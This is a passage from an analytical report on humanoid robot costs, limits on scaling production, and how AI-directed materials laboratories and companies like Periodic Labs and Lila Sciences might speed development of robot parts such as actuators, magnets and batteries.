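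Unitree's quadrupeds show the opposite pattern. The cost of making one fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025, but the margin rose from 42 to 55 percent, so prices fell by only about 30 percent.

Markups can't keep falling for long. Unitree's margin is 63 percent, so it could cut its humanoid prices by at most 63 percent before selling below cost. Competition is already pushing down prices for robots that perform at shows. The daily rent for a humanoid worth 100,000 yuan fell from 25,000 yuan in early 2025 to 2,199 a year later, according to Humanoid.guide, which cites a Korean newspaper. Industrial robots, which factories have bought for decades, became about 13 percent cheaper in 2025, and some makers have since raised their prices.

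### Cheaper parts and simpler designs

Knuhtsen and colleagues examined the design of Unitree's G1 and talked to suppliers, and estimate that its parts cost $8,976. This is plausible given Unitree's average production cost of 61,000 yuan (about $8,900), although that figure also includes labour and covers other models. Knuhtsen and colleagues also estimate that actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of a humanoid's parts cost, somewhat above McKinsey's estimate of 40 to 60 percent. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that robots have no standard list of parts, so any breakdown of their cost is approximate.

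The analysts also give figures for several changes that made parts cheaper:

| Change | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Chinese components instead of Western ones | 20–40% |
| Low-ratio planetary gears instead of strain wave gears | Up to 80% |
| Chinese strain wave gears instead of Japanese ones | Sometimes about two-thirds |
| Motors that Unitree makes itself instead of Western ones | Up to 60–70% |
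| A newly discovered material | None reported |

These savings overlap and apply to different parts, so adding them up would not show each one's share of the total fall. But if the 20 to 40 percent discount applied to every part of a G1, the same parts would cost roughly $11,000 to $15,000 from Western suppliers.

Planetary gears are cheaper than strain wave gears because they are simpler to make, and many workshops can cut them on standard machines. A strain wave gear takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment so that the thin cup can flex, and the Japanese company Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect the process. Unitree accepted larger motors that ran hot in exchange for cheaper gears. The first G1 could hold 2 to 3 kg with bent arms for two or three minutes before it had to cool down. Current G1s hold 5 kg for 10 to 15 minutes. Unitree appears to have achieved this with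 smoother magnet shapes, more tightly packed copper and a fan in the pelvis, though the analysts had no endurance data from the company.

Making a robot lighter saves money on several parts. Noetix cut the weight of its humanoid robot Bumi to 12 kg by using composites and adding metal only where the body needed it, which allowed smaller motors and batteries, according to TechNode's *After new funding, Noetix Robotics explains how it built a humanoid robot* (2025). The company also designs its own control boards and buys almost all its components in China.

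Larger production lowered Unitree's costs as well. Its finance chief told investors that better production processes had cut the cost of quadrupeds considerably and larger orders had cut purchasing costs to some extent. Cheng explains in *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* that the company reuses joint drives, structures and battery software across its quadrupeds and humanoids. Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), so much of its experience with joints came from quadrupeds.

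An experience curve for a whole robot would probably overstate future savings. If makers have built 20,000 humanoids and go on to build 5 million, production doubles eight times, which would cut costs by 83 percent at 20 percent per doubling. But factories already make cameras, bearings and battery cells in enormous numbers, and 5 million robots would hardly add to the total. If only the actuators follow the curve and they account for 60 percent of the parts cost, the robot becomes 50 percent cheaper.

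### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in April 2026 how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that this happens at the end of 2027, that money does not limit the expansion, and that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run it. Their ranges therefore leave out any gain from superintelligent managers or from robots that build robots.

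| Robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | Plausible or ambitious yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No estimate | No estimate |
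| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would take unusually good luck, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. The recent doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth, because it started from a few hundred robots, and few of those were bought for useful work.

The two also looked at how production grew in past emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. The United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years, with huge government funding. In the most comparable cases, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase for robots would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their final range is lower because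 it allows for factories and parts.

A new factory in China takes six to nine months to build at best, and usually 10 to 12. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. A new factory takes Western companies two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take them only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 10 square kilometres of floor space, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

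Reducers are the scarcest parts. Suppliers make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the estimate needs six, so current supply is enough for 500,000 robots a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, because suppliers make 2 million a year and each robot needs four. The supply of strain wave gears is enough for a million robots a year, that of torque sensors and precise encoders for 1.25 million, and that of servo motors for about 4.5 million. These limits assume that robot makers could buy the entire world supply. Giving robots skilful hands could triple the number of reducers each one needs.

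Output of humanoids would have to grow about thirtyfold to reach the current limit of 500,000, and by then the limit will probably be higher. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, or to grow 10 to 30 times if demand surges. Such growth is believable for planetary gears because many workshops can cut them. But the limit also depends on the robot's design. If each humanoid used 25 planetary reducers and no other kind, today's output of 3 million would be enough for only 120,000 robots.

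Chinese companies are already expanding in the harder kinds of manufacturing. Leaderdrive's share of China's market for strain wave gears has roughly tripled since 2018, according to The Body Problem, a newsletter on robotics. Machine tools may be a weaker point for China, because two Japanese companies and Germany's Siemens still hold 69 percent of the Chinese market for computer-controlled machining.

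### Magnets and export controls

Robot motors also need strong magnets, and China makes around 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets. The total quantity should not be a problem for some time. If a humanoid needs 3 kg of magnets, a million humanoids need 3,000 tonnes, less than 2 percent of the more than 200,000 tonnes the world makes each year.

Access is a bigger risk for makers outside China. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The rare earths include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* reports that Elon Musk told investors in spring 2025 that the controls were limiting production of Tesla's Optimus. A licensing rule can stop deliveries within days, and new mines and magnet factories take years to build.

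Ordinary ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they reach only about 0.4 tesla, compared with 1.4 for the best neodymium magnets. With ferrite magnets, the coils in a motor of the same shape would produce roughly 12 times as much heat for the same torque. A robot maker would do better to keep neodymium and reduce the need for dysprosium, for example by cooling the motors so that the magnets never get very hot. AI could help with this redesign now, since no new magnetic material is needed.

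### What AI could save in factories

AI could also make robots cheaper by improving how factories work, but the savings in the robot maker's own plant are limited. Materials and bought-in parts accounted for 80 percent of Unitree's production costs in the first nine months of 2025, and direct labour for 8 percent. The World Economic Forum reported in 2021 that the battery maker CATL had raised labour productivity at its Ningde factory by 75 percent in three years, using AI and other data analysis, so AI's own contribution was probably smaller. Even a 75 percent rise in labour productivity at Unitree would cut production costs by only about 3 percent.

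Better process control should save more at suppliers, especially new ones. Higher yields contributed only 2 percent of the fall in battery costs, partly because yields were already high. The share of cathode material that ended up in cells rose from 89 to 92 percent, and raising it to 98 percent would save another 6 percent of the material's cost. But on a new line where only half the parts are good, raising the yield to 90 percent cuts the cost of each good part by 44 percent.

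The 2 percent figure may also understate what process control did for batteries. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that better manufacturing helped cells use more of their cathode's capacity, which contributed 9.5 percent. Lower running costs at a given factory size, which they link to faster automated production, contributed another 6 percent. Process control therefore accounts for between 2 and 18 percent of the fall, still well below chemistry's contribution.

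A higher yield would also relieve the shortage of reducers. If software that adjusts the grinding machines raised the share of gears that pass inspection from 70 to 90 percent, a factory could sell 29 percent more gears without buying another machine. Across the whole industry, that would lift the limit from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 640,000.

Planning could save time as well as money. Chinese companies build factories in less than half the time Western companies usually take, and they did so before AI could help much. Part of the difference comes from permits and nearby suppliers, which planning software can't replace. But AI could check designs, prepare permit applications and schedule the installation of equipment. If that let a Western factory with a capacity of 100,000 robots a year open nine months earlier, its owner could sell up to 75,000 more robots.

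Redesigning a part offers a similar saving. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree can turn a new actuator design into a sample within weeks, while a Western company may need more than three months for a custom motor and gearbox. AI could cut the weeks the Western company spends agreeing on specifications with its suppliers, but not the six to eight weeks it then waits for samples.

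## Companies running AI-directed materials laboratories and the dates they give

Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences, CuspAI, Radical AI and Orbital Industries are young companies that use AI to look for new materials. Together they have raised at least $1.5 billion, less than half of what QuantumScape has lost developing one battery cell. They talk a lot about speed, but few say when a material will be ready.

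### A scale for results

| Result | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A calculation suggests that the material could exist and be useful | GNoME's 528 possible lithium conductors |
| Sample made | Chemists can make at least a little of it | The A-Lab's powders |
| Property measured | The maker knows how well it performs | Na₂LiYCl₆, which conducts far too poorly |
| Outside replication | Another laboratory can make it too | 736 of GNoME's crystals, for structure only |
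| Customer's trial | It works in a buyer's product | Factorial's cells in a Stellantis test car |
| Product on sale | A factory can make it at a price buyers accept | Silicon-carbon anodes in phones |

A company can skip a step, for instance by selling a material that no outsider has replicated. It can also reach the last step with a material that people found without AI. Software revenue does not count on this scale, because a customer can pay for a model that never leads to a new material.

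Language models are already better at finding new materials by calculation than at working out how to make them. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests language models on finding electrical insulators that carry heat out of stacked computer chips. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of four new materials per run by calculation, but only one of its materials had a plausible recipe. The other six models found between 1.3 and 3.4 per run, none with a plausible recipe. Chemists have to work out a recipe before they can make a material, though newer models may well do better at this step.

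The register below goes by public evidence, so a company with unpublished results could be further along.

| Company | Money raised | Target | Date given | Furthest result | Use in robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | $300 million (September 2025) | Superconductors, magnets, heat shields | None known | Samples made | Magnets, if it finds any |
| Lila Sciences | $550 million (by October 2025) | Catalysts, metals, thin films | None known | Property measured | None so far |
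| CuspAI | $100 million (September 2025), $450 million (July 2026) | Carbon capture, clean water and others | None known | Prediction | None so far |
| Radical AI | $55 million (July 2025) | Alloys for hypersonic flight | None known | Samples made | None so far |
| Orbital Industries | $50 million (May 2026), plus earlier rounds | Carbon capture and data-centre materials | 2025, for a trial with Amazon | Customer's trial announced | None so far |
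| SES AI | About $300 million (2022 listing) | Battery electrolytes | 2025, for lithium-metal car cells | Customer's trial | A cell for humanoids |
| Mitra Chem | $60 million (2023), plus earlier rounds | Iron-based cathodes | None known | Customer's trial | Possible, in batteries |
| Chemix | $20 million (2024), plus earlier rounds | Battery electrolytes | None known | Property measured | Possible, in batteries |
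| Aionics | Small seed funding | Battery electrolytes | None known | Property measured | Possible, in batteries |
| Google DeepMind | Its own funds | Superconductors and others | 2026, to open a laboratory | Prediction | None so far |

### Periodic Labs

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the GNoME work at DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs in 2025. Their main goal is a better superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance below a critical temperature. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Cubuk puts the record critical temperature at normal pressure at about 135 kelvin (−138 °C) and says that beating it would be a simple test of the company's progress. Fedus hopes for 200 kelvin (−73 °C). Cubuk again names new superconductors as a goal in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup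 to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026). Neither founder gives a date in these sources.

Superconductors suit this kind of search because, according to Cubuk, their critical temperature depends mostly on crystal structure and much less on defects and grains that nobody can simulate yet. A magnet's coercivity depends mostly on those defects and grains. A record superconductor, though impressive, would therefore be only weak evidence that Periodic could find a better magnet for a robot's motors.

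A superconductor that works only below −73 °C would not do much for the motors directly either. Its coils would avoid most of the heat that copper produces, but every joint would need a refrigerator. Earlier superconductors were also slow to become useful wire. In 1987 physicists found the first one that works in liquid nitrogen, but manufacturers weren't selling long lengths of tape made from it until the mid-2000s. The material is a brittle ceramic, and current passes poorly between its grains unless they line up.

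Periodic's first laboratory mixes powders and heats them until they react, as the A-Lab does. Cubuk compares the skill required to that of a coffee-making robot at San Francisco's airport. Midha (2025) says in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that the company was building these laboratories in September 2025 and already helping chip makers with heat problems. Midha's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led the $300 million funding round. Contrary Research says Periodic reportedly had revenue from semiconductor customers by March 2026.

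The founders' case for an expensive laboratory is that the published data are too poor to learn from. One of their engineers found that reported values of a single physical property differed by many orders of magnitude. Chemists' measurements of the energy needed to form a compound are so noisy that a model trained on them can't predict the next one. More data from the internet would not fix this. Cubuk's argument is that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data N:

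error ∝ N^−a

For tasks like those in the training data, the exponent a may be fairly large. If it is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. For a task far from the training data, a may be much smaller, and at 0.05 halving the error takes about a million times as much data. A laboratory can keep its training data close to its tasks by running the experiments it cares about.

For the same reason, Periodic is limited in what it can promise its customers. Fedus says it is an open question how well a model trained on superconductors will do with magnets, and expects the answer to differ for fluid mechanics. If little of what the model learns carries over, the company will need new experiments for each kind of material, and a robot maker looking for a magnet would gain little from Periodic's work on superconductors.

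Once a small powder laboratory was running, the first shortage was of people to interpret the results. In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Fedus says the scientists reported that they could not make sense of so much data and needed help. In KAIST's battery laboratory, by contrast, cycling the cells takes 98 percent of the time. AI can therefore remove far more of the delay from a powder laboratory than from a battery laboratory, at least until someone has to test how the powder ages.

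Periodic had difficulty recording its scientists' work. It needs to know the purpose and method of each experiment, because a result alone is of little use later. The company tried having scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploads from laboratory notebooks.

In mid-September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. The model has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory. 机器之心 reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark Periodic built.

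Reading these patterns is a sensible place to start. The dispute over the A-Lab was largely about software that misread them, and a laboratory that misidentifies its products will train its models on wrong answers. But a model trained on one laboratory's patterns has an advantage on a test from the same laboratory. Anyone who wants to use Neon elsewhere would get a better test from patterns recorded on other people's instruments, including patterns from mixtures and disordered crystals. Where two elements can't be told apart with X-rays, a laboratory also needs another kind of measurement, however good the model is.

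Neon is a tool, so it does not move Periodic up the scale. The company has made samples and trained Neon on data from them, but it has not announced a new superconductor or magnet. Investors have nonetheless raised their valuation of the company from $1.3 billion to $7 billion or more. gentic.news, citing Forbes, reported that Periodic was in advanced talks in spring 2026 to raise at least $500 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Contrary Research could not confirm by June that the deal had closed. For comparison, Contrary Research lists Schrödinger, a public company that sells simulation software to chemists, at $1.1 billion, with 2025 revenue of $256 million.

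### Lila Sciences

Lila has a broader programme and has raised more money. Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) describes Lila's aim as "scientific superintelligence", which it hopes to reach by pairing AI models with automated laboratories. Much of its work is in biology, where it designs proteins and other medicines.

AI directs robot arms, mobile robots and measuring instruments in what Lila Sciences calls an AI Science Factory, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. A customer brings a problem, such as a coating that must resist corrosion, and a model called Lila Iris proposes candidates and the experiments to test them. The results then go into the model's next round of training. Lila lists very stable metals, catalysts and thin films among its materials, and says its agents take minutes or hours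 to finish some workflows that take people days to weeks. Its example of this speedup comes from its work on medicines, and a materials team would save as much time only on reading, planning and analysis.

The best-defined target is a catalyst for making hydrogen from water. The half of that reaction that releases oxygen currently works best with iridium, one of the rarest metals on Earth. John Gregoire, who runs Lila's physical sciences, told Latitude Media that replacing iridium is a good example problem because only one critical material is missing. He did not say when Lila would have a replacement.

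Lila says one of its laboratories found promising catalysts within a couple of months of starting up. Mentat's *The catalyst claim that grew in transit* reports that they contain only cheap, abundant elements and perform about as well as platinum for the oxygen reaction. It also reports that the company's claim about cost grew tenfold between a podcast and a conference appearance, with no new data.

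Platinum is an odd standard here, because it is a mediocre catalyst for the oxygen reaction. Iridium is the better benchmark, but only in acid, since manufacturers already use nickel and iron in alkaline water. A cheap catalyst would be a breakthrough if it survived for thousands of hours in acid, where most cheap metals dissolve. The cost claim is also easy to inflate, because iridium has cost roughly 10,000 times as much per kilogram as nickel in recent years. Almost any nickel catalyst could count as thousands of times cheaper, even if it failed quickly.

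The catalyst therefore belongs at the third step, where the company itself has measured the property. Lila could move it to the fourth by sending samples to a university laboratory for a long test in acid. The catalyst would not help a battery-powered robot, but a laboratory that can search for corrosion-resistant coatings could also search for wear-resistant ones for gears.

### CuspAI, Radical AI, Orbital and DeepMind

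CuspAI, a British company, started with models that propose materials with requested properties. Fortune (2025) put its value at $520 million in September 2025, and ten months later it was $2.6 billion. Dina (2026), in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, reports that its new AI Materials Foundry has more than 45 partners. Involving potential buyers before a material is ready to sell could shorten the wait for a customer trial. Hyundai Motor Group, which owns Boston Dynamics, is an investor, so CuspAI has an obvious route into robot parts if it decides to pursue them.

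Radical AI runs robotic laboratories at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. It has a US Air Force contract for high-entropy alloys (mixtures of several metals in similar amounts) for use in aircraft that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The investment arm of RTX, which owns the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, led its funding round. According to GE, a new material takes 10 to 12 years to enter a critical use in a jet engine. Even if Radical AI found its alloy in 2026 and halved that time, the alloy would not fly until the early 2030s. A robot's frame could use a new alloy sooner, but the frame doesn't need to withstand such heat.

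Orbital Industries, which the former DeepMind researcher Jonathan Godwin founded as Orbital Materials, intends to make and sell its materials itself. It also uses AI to improve the manufacturing process and builds the necessary hardware, according to Fortune (2026). Orbital is therefore taking on the scale-up work that ruins many materials companies, but its engineers will learn early if a material is hard to make. In December 2024, Amazon said it would begin testing Orbital's carbon-capture material in a data centre in 2025, which is one of the few dates in the register that an outsider can check.

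DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain during 2026. It planned to make and characterise hundreds of materials a day, with superconductors among the first targets, but gave no date for a discovery. The A-Lab attempted three to four materials a day in its first run. At 200 a day, one laboratory would take just over two years to attempt as many materials as there were protein structures in AlphaFold's training data.

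### Battery specialists

Companies that work only on batteries do work more directly relevant to robots. SES AI began by developing lithium-metal cells and said in 2021 that it planned to produce them commercially for cars in 2025. Carmakers tested the cells, but the company had not begun mass production by the end of 2025. By then it had turned to other products, including drone batteries and software for finding electrolyte molecules.

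In January 2025, SES AI also presented a cylindrical cell for humanoids, with an electrolyte that the company says it found with AI. Of the results in the register, this one relates most directly to a robot part. The cell is a standard size, 21 mm wide and 70 mm long, so a robot maker could try it without designing a new pack. A simple test of whether the AI helped would be to fill half of a batch of cells with the new electrolyte and half with a good ordinary one, then cycle both until they wear out.

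Mitra Chem makes iron-based cathode powders closely related to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which chemists have known since the 1990s. General Motors led its $60 million funding round in 2023 and said that Mitra Chem could simulate, make and test thousands of cathode designs a month, in amounts from grams to kilograms. The ability to make kilograms matters more than the number of designs, because LFP took years to make consistently and testing larger batches can reveal some production problems early. Robots that charge several times a day would benefit from a cheap, long-lasting cathode.

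Chemix and Aionics design electrolytes, which existing factories can often use with little change. Aionics worked with Cellforce, Porsche's battery subsidiary, on an electrolyte for silicon anodes. In 2025, Porsche dropped its plan for Cellforce to mass-produce cells. A good electrolyte can thus fail to reach the market because the cell it was designed for is never mass-produced.

### The withdrawn study of AI in a materials company

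For a few months, an economics paper seemed to be the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research in industry. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in late 2024. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company, which had supposedly given them, at different, randomly chosen times, an AI tool that proposed materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more prototypes using the new materials. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, and the weakest gained little.

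The numbers were unusually useful because they tracked materials from discovery to product, and the gain shrank believably at each step. MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper. In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew the field asked them how the tool worked and how the company had gained so much from it. When they could not resolve the questions, they took them to MIT.

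In May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Toner-Rodgers had left the university. MIT did not publish its findings, citing student privacy, so nobody outside can separate any good data from the bad. The 44 percent figure and any forecast that relies on it should carry no weight.

Searches such as Clio's show gains of a few times over a reasonable alternative, but only for one task in one laboratory. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) analysed 41 million scientific papers. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics. Ambitious scientists with large teams may be more likely to adopt AI, so the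 tools probably caused only part of the difference in output. Much work also remains between publishing a paper and making a part that a robot can use.

A company could run the missing experiment. It would give an AI system to half of its teams, chosen at random, and count how many materials from each half were made and measured, tried by a customer, and sold. The count of measured samples might be ready in a year, but the count of sales would take much longer, which is one reason good evidence on finished products will arrive later than the tools.

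### The Genesis Mission and other public programmes

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to connect the US Department of Energy's supercomputers, data and laboratories with AI. It grew to nearly 300 research projects in its first year and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, which credits Bloomberg.

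Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year. However, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that research productivity in the United States, measured as economic growth per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. If that decline continued, AI would have to make researchers about 3.4 times as productive to achieve a net doubling in ten years.

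Whether the programme succeeds will depend largely on how success is measured. One of its officials cites electricity grid simulations that run 1,000 times faster, and the government could claim a doubling almost at once if it counted simulations. The Materials Genome Initiative had the same problem with its promise to halve the time to market. For robots, useful measures would be the time from a stated need to a qualified part and the number of qualified parts per research dollar.

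The projects are mostly about energy and basic science. SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, will lead one on what it calls "Super Intelligence (SI)-driven autonomous discovery in catalysis", which the Department of Energy announced in October. It also has a role in eight others, in fields including quantum materials, microelectronics and fusion. Outside the United States, the Canadian government gave the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium C$200 million in 2023 for self-driving laboratories, and the British government has invested in CuspAI.

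Public laboratories could help robot makers most by testing other people's claims. A company has little reason to pay an outside team to repeat its best result, and a university gets little credit for repeating someone else's. If a programme the size of the Genesis Mission set aside some of its furnaces and test channels for this work, a buyer could learn within months whether a promising magnet or electrolyte still works when another laboratory makes it.

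## Adding up the stages: how much time AI could save

Few of the companies that search for materials with AI publish dates, but the stages of development are enough for a rough estimate. For a part that a team develops in repeated rounds,

total time = rounds × (thinking + making + testing) + qualification + factory

Thinking includes reading, calculating and choosing what to make next. A round ends when the team has results that affect its next choice, so 50 samples tested side by side count as one round.

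Suppose a new material needs 20 rounds, each with two months of thinking, one month of making samples and three months of testing them. The rounds take ten years, and qualification and factory construction take another four. The table shows the effect of speeding up this imaginary programme step by step.

| Change | Rounds (years) | Qualification and factory (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
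| None | 10.0 | 4 | 14.0 |
| No thinking time | 6.7 | 4 | 10.7 |
| Also 5 rounds instead of 20 | 1.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Also two-week tests | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |

The changes rank differently when made one at a time. Instant thinking alone saves 3.3 years, less than a quarter of the programme, if the AI still needs as many experiments as people do. Two-week tests alone save 4.2 years. Cutting the rounds to five saves 7.5 years, more than half the programme, even if the AI thinks no faster than a person.

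The terms also affect one another. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that people lose interest in an idea when they have to wait three months for an answer, and that quick answers lead them to ask different questions. Shorter tests may therefore reduce the number of rounds a human team needs.

### Overlapping the last four years

After all three changes, qualification and construction take four years, or 86 percent of the remaining time. Even if an AI picked the right material on the first day, the programme would be only 3.5 times as fast as before. Any further saving has to come from shortening those two stages or starting them sooner.

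Suppose that qualification and factory construction take two years each. A company that starts both at once could finish in 2.6 years instead of 4.6. But buyers usually want to test parts from the line that will supply them, so the company might have to spend another six months repeating some tests on parts from the new factory, for a total of 3.1 years.

The company mainly risks losing money. If the factory costs $200 million and there is a 30 percent chance that a failed test makes half the equipment useless, the expected loss is $30 million. If replacing the equipment takes a year, the expected delay is about four months, much less than the 18 months saved. A buyer in a hurry could reasonably pay for that risk. The US government did so in 2020, when it paid companies to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before their trials finished.

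Ordering the equipment during research is riskier, because the team does not yet know which material the factory will make. Drop-in changes avoid this problem because they use an existing factory.

### Estimates for three parts

The next table applies the formula to an electrolyte additive for existing battery lines, a redesigned joint drive and a new solid-state chemistry. The inputs are assumptions that roughly fit the test times and histories in earlier sections. Times are in months, except the totals.

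| Part | AI's help | Rounds | Thinking per round | Making per round | Testing per round | Qualification | Factory | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Additive | Low | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Additive | High | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Joint drive | None | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Joint drive | Low | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2.1 |
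| Joint drive | High | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Solid-state cell | None | 20 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 24 | 36 | 16.7 |
| Solid-state cell | Low | 15 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 24 | 36 | 11.9 |
| Solid-state cell | High | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 24 | 5.0 |

The high case for the additive assumes that early prediction of battery life replaces the full life test in all but the last round, which cuts the average test to one month. In the low case, the additive changes how the cell ages, so the prediction fails and the team runs a full test in every round. The "factory" months cover trials on the production line and finding a supplier.

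For the joint drive, the high case assumes that simulation replaces half of the prototypes, and that the maker has its own workshop and orders its casting die before qualification ends. The drive must still run at high torque for about four months to show that its gears last, so five months of qualification is close to the minimum.

The solid-state rounds include experiments with machine settings on a pilot line, and the factory term includes building that line. Without AI, the total is close to QuantumScape's 15 years of work, with larger-scale production planned for 2028. Six rounds is the boldest assumption in the table, because the ceramic, its boundary with the lithium and the manufacturing process must all work together. With 12 rounds, the high case would take 6.5 years.

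AI brings each part to market 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in the low cases and about three times as fast in the high cases. The time saved varies much more, from about six months for the joint drive in the low case to nearly 12 years for the solid-state cell in the high case. A robot maker that starts all three projects today would still get the joint drive and the additive first.

The estimates also assume that each project succeeds. If each of five independent teams has a 20 percent chance of making a new chemistry work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. Inexpensive AI reasoning could make it possible to fund more teams, provided that they have laboratories. But Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns that researchers who use the same or similar models tend to arrive at similar ideas. Five teams that rely on the same AI might therefore all fail for the same reason.

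### Whether intelligence can replace experiments

More than half of the gap between the low and high cases comes from the research rounds. The time AI could save therefore depends heavily on how many experiments better thinking can replace, and people who build AI for science disagree about this.

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-worthy discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. In this view, brute-force experimentation finds a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Beam says most Nobel Prizes in biology went to people who connected previously separate areas of the field.

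Liam Fedus of Periodic Labs considers laboratory work more important. In an interview that 机器之心 reported, he imagines a superintelligence that knows everything ever published, discards claims that contradict one another and runs simulations. He says it would still have several hypotheses left, and only an experiment could show which is true.

The article contrasts this with mathematics, where software can check a formal proof. No comparable software can confirm that an alloy will not crack when heated. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. On average, the model used about as much computing per result as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

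Both views can hold at once, as a simple example shows. Suppose that one of 1,000 known additives works, and that a laboratory can test 50 at a time. Testing them in random order takes 10.5 rounds on average. The average falls to 1.5 rounds if a chemist's theory correctly rules out 900 of the additives, or if the laboratory has 500 test channels and no theory. Intelligence and equipment can therefore replace each other in a search through a known list. If the right molecule is not on the list, more channels do not help and somebody has to have a new idea, as Beam argues. But even with a perfect theory, the laboratory still has to run the last round of tests, as Fedus argues.

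Battery history has examples of both. With a better theory, researchers could have found the solvent for graphite anodes years earlier, but only furnace tests could show that QuantumScape's ceramic would survive fast heating. Both men also have commercial reasons for their emphasis, since Lila develops a model for scientific reasoning and Periodic has spent heavily on its laboratory.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, tries to list what limits the value of extra intelligence. It starts with the speed of the outside world and gives hardware and materials science as examples. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, so a large project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. The other limits are missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. For a battery, these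 correspond roughly to unpublished failures, the growth of cracks, the buyer's qualification tests and the ceiling on energy per kilogram.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing faster kinds of experiment. He thinks having many more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent. One of his reasons is that many of these discoveries came late. For example, biologists had known of the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He gives no such figure for materials. A participant in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* considers even Amodei's view too cautious, and doubts anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable.

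Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They criticise people who point out that clinical trials will delay new drugs but don't go on to ask how to make the trials faster. For robot parts, laboratories can already speed up testing by predicting battery life from early cycles, and buyers can do so by accepting a part with a shorter proven life.

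Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. This gap makes AI more useful for developing the joint drive than the solid-state cell. A program can check a gearbox's weight and stiffness in minutes, so an AI can try thousands of designs before anyone builds one. It has no such check for whether a new boundary between lithium and ceramic will survive a thousand cycles.

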